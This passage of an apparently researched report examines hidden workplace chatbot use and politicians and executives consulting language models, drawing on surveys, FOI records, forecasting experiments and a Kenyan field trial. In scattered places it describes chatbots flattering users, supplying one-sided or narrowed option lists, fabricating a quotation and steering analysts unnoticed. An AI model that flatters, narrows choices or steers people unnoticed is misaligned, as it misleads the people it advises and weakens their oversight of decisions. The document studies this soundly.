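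People also worry about how they will look. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Workers may fear that if they reveal a chatbot wrote their best report, their employer will wonder why it needs them. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas agreed that this fear is part of why people hide their use of AI, along with a feeling that using it is a kind of plagiarism. Others may want to keep the time they save. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers, and quotes someone who did two weeks' work in an hour and wondered whether to tell the boss.

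Imas expected the shame to fade as institutions settled on rules. It had not faded by November 2026, when *Workers are increasingly looking for ways to hide their AI usage* (Cawley, 2026) described concealment as growing.

### What people admit

The Melbourne and KPMG survey covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries, but its findings about work come from the roughly 32,000 who had jobs, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who used AI, 44 percent said they had used it in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use.

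Both figures count everyone who did not answer "never". The 44 percent includes 13 points from people who said they broke the rules "rarely", so 31 percent said they did so at least sometimes. For avoiding revealing their use, the share who did so at least sometimes is 42 percent. Since 27 percent of employees never used AI at work, these shares correspond to about 23 and 31 percent of all employees (author's arithmetic).

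Policy breaches and similar behaviour were most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may not work. They may be right, but part of the difference could come from how breaches are defined, because any use breaks a ban and employees without a policy have few rules they could break.

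The survey also found that 70 percent of AI users relied on free public tools and 42 percent on tools from their employer (people could choose both). Many of the 58 percent who used only tools their employer did not provide may have had permission.

### Asking about other people

People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas tested this by asking 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students put the share among their peers at about 90 percent. The students are one another's peers, so the two figures should be about the same.

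The researchers asked other students to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame and fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90 percent than to 60.

Shame probably explains some of the gap, but students may also overestimate how much others use AI. A friend who often talks about ChatGPT is easier to remember than one who never uses it. The second survey collected students' opinions about the gap, and those students could be wrong about their peers in the same way as the students in the first.

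The result also doesn't justify correcting workplace surveys by multiplying every figure by one and a half. Imas points out that surveys could overstate use at a company that encourages AI, because employees who dislike the tools might claim to use them.

A list experiment would suit workplaces better. Researchers would show a random half of employees four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk this week", and ask only how many are true. The other half would see the same four plus "I used a chatbot my employer has not approved." If the average answer is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30 percent of employees have used an unapproved chatbot, and none has had to admit it individually.

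### Estimates for 2026

The three available estimates for 2026 come from companies that sell IT products or services. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) covers a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services to businesses. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) covers one by TrustedTech, an IT company. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports an estimate by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures.

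| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations | Using AI outside the IT department's control | Between a fifth and a third |
| TrustedTech | Employees below decision-maker level | Using unapproved AI | 31 percent |
| TrustedTech | Decision-makers | Using unapproved AI | 65 percent |
| PagerDuty | Office workers | Using AI tools that company rules forbid | 66 percent |

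Between a fifth and a third of employees probably use AI without approval. Lenovo's range includes both TrustedTech's figure for ordinary employees and the 23 percent of all employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey who broke the rules at least sometimes. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because the three surveys asked different questions and people may have under-reported in all of them. PagerDuty's figure is hard to reconcile with the others if it describes regular use by all office workers, but it may include people who broke a rule once.

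Network logs don't depend on workers to report their chatbot use honestly. Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* reports that the security company Zscaler, which monitors its customers' internet traffic, counted 115 billion "transactions" with ChatGPT in 2025, or about 315 million a day (author's arithmetic). But a transaction is a message between computers, and one conversation can produce many of them. The total doesn't separate approved from unapproved accounts, and company logs would miss an employee who photographs a document and asks a chatbot about it on her own phone. Zscaler also sells protection against the traffic it counts. A monthly count of the people using unapproved accounts at the same companies would be more useful.

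The most quoted figures have an even weaker basis. Fortune (2025) reported in August that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. The figures came from a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that promotes systems for AI agents. In a critique, the podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that the report is based on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, not the 150 and 350 that Fortune gave. All four authors were working on AI agents, the technology the report recommends, but the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Reporters could not freely download the report when the story spread.

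Wiblin mainly criticizes another claim from the report, that 95 percent of companies' AI projects fail, but the 90 percent figure comes from the same small study. That figure is also a share of companies, not workers, so a company counts even if only one employee uses a personal account, and that employee's manager might know about it.

### From a private question to a signed ruling

None of these measures shows whether a chatbot's answer ends up in an organization's decision. That is very hard to trace inside a company, but courts publish their decisions. The ruling that Judge Julien Neals withdrew in July 2025 shows every step from a chatbot's answer to a court's decision.

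Judge Neals later said that the intern had used ChatGPT against the office's policy and had not disclosed it. The intern's research went into a draft, which the federal court issued as a ruling under the judge's name before the usual review. Readers had no way to tell which parts came from ChatGPT, and if the ruling had contained no errors, the intern might still be the only person who knew it had been used.

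The case shows that a judge can unknowingly give formal authority to a chatbot's work, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT decided the dispute. Similarly, the acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales behind notices sent in his name. There, however, the people who used ChatGPT already had the power to choose the grants.

Hidden use also undermines the sensible practice of checking work less closely when its author has a good record. A manager might sign a memo after a quick look because its author has been right about such matters for ten years, though she would read the same text from a new employee more carefully. If a chatbot supplied the recommendation and the author didn't check it, his record is no longer a good reason to trust the memo, but the manager can't know that.

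Each of these steps seems common. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 42 percent of employees who used AI said they at least sometimes relied on its output without evaluating it, and 39 percent said they at least sometimes presented AI-generated content as their own. The survey can't show how often both happened with the same document, or how often that document was important. AI's role can also go unmentioned when workers have no need to hide it, as with the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, who rarely mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated.

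A second Fortune article, from September 2025, describes a higher-stakes case. Emergency physicians at a health system were entering patients' symptoms into an AI feature to reach diagnoses faster. The health system knew that its doctors used the decision software it had approved, but it didn't know they were also using this other feature. The article treats this as a breach of privacy law, but it could also have affected patients' treatment. Fortune doesn't name the health system, so outsiders can't check the account or find out whether the AI changed any diagnosis.

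### Who could stop it

Hidden use could mean that AI systems influence more decisions than any record shows. It also weakens employers' control. When OpenAI paused its most capable models, its managers knew where those models were running, but a company whose staff use personal accounts can cancel all its AI contracts without ending that use. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would continue even if the rules forbade it and they could face disciplinary action.

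Some employees also connect AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Rowe reports a November 2025 survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States for the security company BlackFog, in which about half of employees admitted doing this. BlackFog has a commercial interest in such findings, and a connection could be as minor as a calendar plug-in. But if an employee links a chatbot to the customer database and then leaves, her colleagues may depend on a process that none of them understands.

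Most of the known uses are fairly ordinary. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists drafting, summarizing, programming, data analysis, presentations, messages to customers and some support for operational decisions. The material people paste into chatbots fits this list. In PagerDuty's survey, 43 percent had entered work emails, 40 percent meeting notes, 34 percent customer data and 31 percent financial or other confidential documents, according to Channeltrends' *66 % zaměstnanců obchází zákaz AI*. These figures are worrying for privacy, but people who paste in an email usually want help with a reply.

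Hidden use is also scattered among individuals, and an organization can hardly replace staff with software it doesn't know about. If the chatbots disappeared, the employees would still be there, and most could presumably do the work more slowly. In Critch's production web, by contrast, companies buy management software and then replace their managers. However, 43 percent of employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey said they at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without AI. That figure includes approved tools and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that stopping may get harder. Almost half also worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, which resembles the competitive pressure in Critch's story on a small scale.

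Counting unsanctioned use would probably add a great deal of assistance and only a little delegation to the official figures. The main drawback of such use is that supervisors can't tell which of the memos they sign need a closer look. A company could find out more by promising not to punish unsanctioned use for a month and asking staff to mark the recommendations that came from a chatbot. Managers could then check whether they had been reading those memos differently from the others.

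When employees use chatbots without telling their employer, the employer usually still sets the task, and the employee decides whether to accept the chatbot's answer. The employee can easily stop using the chatbot, but the employer can't review or reverse what it doesn't know about. The work affected is usually an email or a summary, though it has included a federal court ruling.

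## Executives and political leaders who consult language models

A prime minister can ask a chatbot for advice without anyone's approval, and his questions can be as hard to trace as those of an employee who hides their chatbot use. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) quotes his examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

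Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. She warned that relying on AI for simple things could make Kristersson overconfident in it. His press secretary replied that nothing security-sensitive ended up in the chatbots, which he used as a sounding board. The reply hardly addressed Dignum's concern about his judgement, and it did not satisfy people worried about secrecy either. According to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, the consultant Jakob Ohlsson argued that a skilled reader could infer the government's strategy from scattered hints in what Kristersson typed.

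*AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson had used AI correctly. The two questions partly support Sundin's view, since a prime minister's staff can check what other countries have done, and looking for the case against one's own view is a good habit. But the writer Signe Krantz warned that chatbots tend to write what the user seems to want. If she is right, Kristersson may sometimes have got back a better-written version of his own opinion, which would be worse than no second opinion because it would feel like independent support.

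There is no public record of these conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed a decision. In another Swedish case, an AI tool's answer did reach the public. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch used an invented quotation from an AI search in a speech. People could catch the error by checking whether the quoted person had said the words, but a one-sided argument from the same tool would have been harder to spot.

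### Seven questions from a minister

Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT while he was the UK's technology secretary is much better documented. In January 2025, his department, DSIT, received a freedom-of-information request for his full ChatGPT history. It refused because separating official conversations from the rest would have cost too much, but it suggested a narrower request. The result was DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), which contains seven questions he asked as a minister and ChatGPT's answers.

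Two of Kyle's questions to ChatGPT were about which podcasts he should appear on. In two others he asked what "digital inclusion" means, and in two more he asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. The remaining question, why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, was the closest to policy. ChatGPT listed ten causes, then added five possible solutions that Kyle had not asked for, including government grants and training programmes.

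If the government later offered such training, that would not show it had followed ChatGPT, because officials often propose training anyway. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said Kyle's use of AI did not replace advice from officials. This is believable, given how basic the questions were.

The podcast questions show on a small scale how a chatbot can narrow a choice. ChatGPT named four podcasts, and Kyle then asked which of those had the most listeners. His question excluded any podcast not on the list, however popular. ChatGPT picked two of the four but said that exact listener figures were not public. The choice of podcast matters little, but a minister could just as easily ask which of four tax changes would raise the most money.

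Such records are rare and incomplete. In April 2025, the department answered two requests about its other ministers on the same day. In one reply, DSIT (2025) said they had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The other request covered four named ministers' use of any generative AI system, and DSIT confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it. At least one of these ministers may therefore have used a different chatbot.

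Records of civil servants' conversations with chatbots may not exist. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) describes a New Scientist report that departments kept no record of what staff typed into Redbox, the civil service's own chatbot. Ministers' offices could store such conversations with the related policy papers, as they do with officials' memos. Researchers could then compare a minister's view before and after a conversation.

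Politicians who use chatbots can also create work for people who haven't asked for AI advice. Min reports that Olle Thorell, a Social Democrat in Sweden's parliament, had ChatGPT write 180 questions to ministers, whose staff had to answer them by a deadline.

### What executives tell pollsters

In surveys, company leaders appear to rely on AI advice far more heavily than Kyle's questions suggest. The best-known survey is by SAP, a business software company. In December 2024, the polling firm Wakefield Research questioned 300 top executives of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. SAP published the results in a press release, *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), and an infographic, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025). Fortune (2025) then reported them in its own words, and the main finding changed between these accounts.

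| Where it appeared | What 44 percent of executives would do or already do |
|---|---|
| SAP's press release | "would override a decision they had already planned to make based on AI insights" |
| SAP's infographic | "would trust generative AI to override a decision they were planning to make" |
| Fortune | "defer to the technology’s reasoning over their own insights" |

In the press release, an executive changes her own plan after learning something from AI. In the infographic, the AI system overrides the plan, and in Fortune's version, executives already defer to AI. Only the press release describes ordinary behavior. An adviser who could never change anyone's plans would be useless, so it is odd that only 44 percent of executives would change theirs in that version.

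Another 38 percent of the executives said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. This doesn't show that they already delegate decisions to it, and the decisions could be anything from reordering paper to buying a competitor. Fifty-five percent said that AI-driven insights had replaced or often bypassed traditional decision-making at their firms, which might include a manager consulting a sales forecast instead of asking her regional heads.

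SAP used the same press release to promote a data product that it says makes AI more reliable, so it had a reason to present executives as eager to trust AI. The infographic gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but 300 interviews would normally have a margin of about 5.7 points (author's arithmetic). Yotzov and colleagues surveyed many more executives and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A more useful survey would ask executives about the last large decision they changed after consulting AI and how they checked the advice.

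### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Experiments are better evidence because they record what people do with advice. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some participants then discussed the question with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast.

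The participants who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. The participants made all the forecasts themselves and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

The researchers offer several explanations. ChatGPT relies on past trends, and Nvidia's price had risen a great deal. People may also give too much weight to a source that sounds authoritative, while in a group they may hold back for fear of looking foolish. The experiment can't separate these causes. A third group that simply thought again for the same length of time would have shown how much of the change came from ChatGPT and how much from reconsidering.

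The result on accuracy is weaker than the result on optimism. Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price, so the more optimistic group might have been more accurate if the price had risen more in those weeks. Short-term share prices are also close to unpredictable, which makes them a good test of overconfidence but a poor test of whether a chatbot gives useful advice about things people can know.

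*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) makes the rise in confidence more puzzling, because it found that GPT-4 was much less overconfident than executives. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure that a return will fall within some range should be right about 80 percent of the time. The paper cites earlier surveys in which executives' ranges for the stock market were right only 36 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with about 10,000 forecasts, each with a range, that GPT-4 made from the past monthly returns of shares. Perhaps the managers who became more confident after consulting a language model asked it for reasons, which it supplies fluently, and seldom asked for a range. GPT-4 was still optimistic, with an average forecast of a 2.2 percent gain in the next month. That would compound to about 30 percent a year (author's arithmetic), far more than shares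 usually return.

Managers would make some kinds of forecasts more accurately if they followed a language model. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a test in which language models and 346 managers predicted which of two ventures would raise more money. The best human results were correct in about three of five comparisons, and the best model was correct in nearly four of five. Adding human judgement to the model's forecasts made them less accurate.

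This second result could matter more for human control than the first. If a company wants accurate forecasts and finds that its managers make them worse, it has a good reason to stop asking the managers. Delegating the forecast to a model might be sensible for a narrow question with a clear answer. But predicting which venture will raise the most money is only part of choosing an investment, and accuracy at that prediction is not a reason to let a model help decide what the investor should want.

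### Business advice in Kenya

Unlike the Nvidia forecasts, the advice tested in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) had real consequences. The study was a randomized field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group got a standard business guide, and the other could ask a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp questions about their businesses. Over about five months, the researchers asked the owners for their revenues and profits.

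On average, the mentor had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

An early version of the paper attributed the gap to struggling owners asking for help with harder problems. A later version found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Struggling owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, which can put a shop that barely breaks even out of business, though it can help one with healthy margins.

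The trial used a model from 2023, and newer models may prompt owners for a shop's margins before recommending a discount. The results rely on the owners' own figures, and differences between subgroups are generally less certain than an overall effect. The trial also had no group with a human mentor, who might have given the same poor suggestions. Still, it is the best evidence available on what AI advice does to a business. It shows that advice alone can lower an owner's income, even when she sets the goal, picks the option and can stop taking the advice at any time.

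### Who writes the list

A minister has to save £50 million from a transport budget and asks a chatbot for options. It suggests closing some rural bus routes, raising fares or delaying a bridge. She studies all three, consults her officials about them and delays the bridge. She has made an informed choice, but she never considered ending a tax break for company cars, because the chatbot didn't suggest it.

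The description of each option matters too. She might read that closing the bus routes would affect 2 percent of the region's 450,000 passengers, or that it would leave 9,000 people without a bus. Both describe the same fact, but she could well decide differently depending on which she reads. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior knows which projects exist but not what each is worth. An adviser who also controls which projects she hears about has more real authority than that model allows for.

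Park gives this a formal version. A behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations an AI system can realistically produce after its vendor has trained it. Suppose a model recommends one option with probability *p*₀ when the question is worded neutrally, and its training lets it depart from that habit only up to some limit, κ. (Park measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) A customer can then get it to favour the other option only if

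κ ≥ ½ ln[1 / (4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))].

If the model recommends its usual option 90 percent of the time, κ must be at least 0.51. At 99 percent, κ must be at least 1.61. So a model that nearly always gives the same recommendation is much harder to move than one that usually does. But nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, so the formula alone can't predict whether a particular model will change its recommendation.

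Park tested models on 20 business dilemmas. Each had one option that fitted the values AI vendors publish, such as safety, and one that served another legitimate aim, such as profit. In one dilemma, contamination at a food company is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production to find the source or keep producing and monitor the contamination. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, rivals and the threat of bankruptcy.

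With neutral wording, small models from OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the vendor-friendly option in all 1,000 answers. Under pressure, OpenAI's model switched to mostly recommending the other option in 15 of 60 cases, and Anthropic's did so in 1. Neither model switched in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

A freely available model switched in 20 of 30 cases before such training and in 5 of 57 after it. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because some of the untrained version's switches may have been random. That version often divided its answers almost evenly, and a model that answered by tossing a coin would count as switching about 44 percent of the time (author's arithmetic).

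Training also changed which group the model put first. When Park asked the same two versions to rank the groups affected by a decision, the untrained version put shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers and the trained version did so in 28 percent. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8 to 42 percent. A board that asks a model how to weigh shareholders against customers would get an answer that depends partly on the vendor's choices, and the board has no neutral version to compare that answer with.

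These findings are about what models recommend when they must pick one of two options after a short prompt. A chief executive can also ask the model for the strongest argument for the option it rejected, and would probably get a decent one.

### Can leaders ignore the advice?

The obvious reply to Park is that leaders have always had advisers and can ignore them. Civil servants also decide which options a minister sees, and they have careers and political views of their own. A chatbot might reduce their control over those options. When Kristersson asked what others had done, he could have learned of a policy his officials had left out. Unlike Albania's AI minister, the chatbots he and Kyle used had no official role that would make anyone feel bound by their advice.

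This reply is good for a leader who knows the subject and has several sources of advice, but weaker for one who doesn't, because people have to recognize bad advice to ignore it. The struggling business owners in Kenya were free to ignore the mentor, and on average they would have been better off if they had. Christiano's manipulated investors also had the right to dismiss their advisers. Influence is also hard to notice, and few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent whose preferred method they had adopted.

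The reply also covers only one leader at a time. A prime minister in Stockholm and a chief executive in Ohio have different human advisers, who make different mistakes, but both may use ChatGPT. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper on forecasts for managers, considers averaging the forecasts of several experts who each have AI assistance. Averaging works because the experts' individual errors partly cancel out, but errors from a shared model don't.

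For example, ten finance ministries might each forecast inflation with a typical error of 1 percentage point. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten forecasts is typically off by about 0.3 points. If they all use the same model, and it adds a shared error of 0.8 points to each ministry's own error of 0.6, each forecast is as accurate as before, so no single ministry would notice anything wrong with its advice. But the average is now typically off by about 0.8 points (author's arithmetic).

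It is unclear how much the advice that real leaders get from language models varies. The two companies' models agreed in all of the neutral answers in Park's study, but Park designed the dilemmas around values that both companies endorse. The models might well give different advice on inflation or defence spending, and leaders who give a model different background information should get different answers.

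Leaders may not always want to ignore the advice. Park suggests that people in an organization divided over, say, safety and speed might be glad to let an AI system decide, since its answer looks technical and nobody has to lose an argument. If this happened often, the organization would get less practice at settling such disputes itself. Park has no data on whether organizations do this, but if they do, advice could become delegation without anyone ordering it.

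A company could test how a chatbot's list of options affects its own managers' decisions. For a series of real decisions, it could show the list to a random half of the managers at the start, and to the other half only after they had written down their own options. If the first group chose from the chatbot's list much more often, that would show that seeing the list first had influenced their decisions.

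In the documented cases, leaders and business owners set the goal and make the final choice, though a chatbot sometimes supplies the options. They can ignore its advice, but the experiments suggest that people often follow it when they shouldn't. The known stakes range from a podcast appearance to a small business's income. No public record connects a major decision by Kristersson or Kyle to a chatbot's answer.
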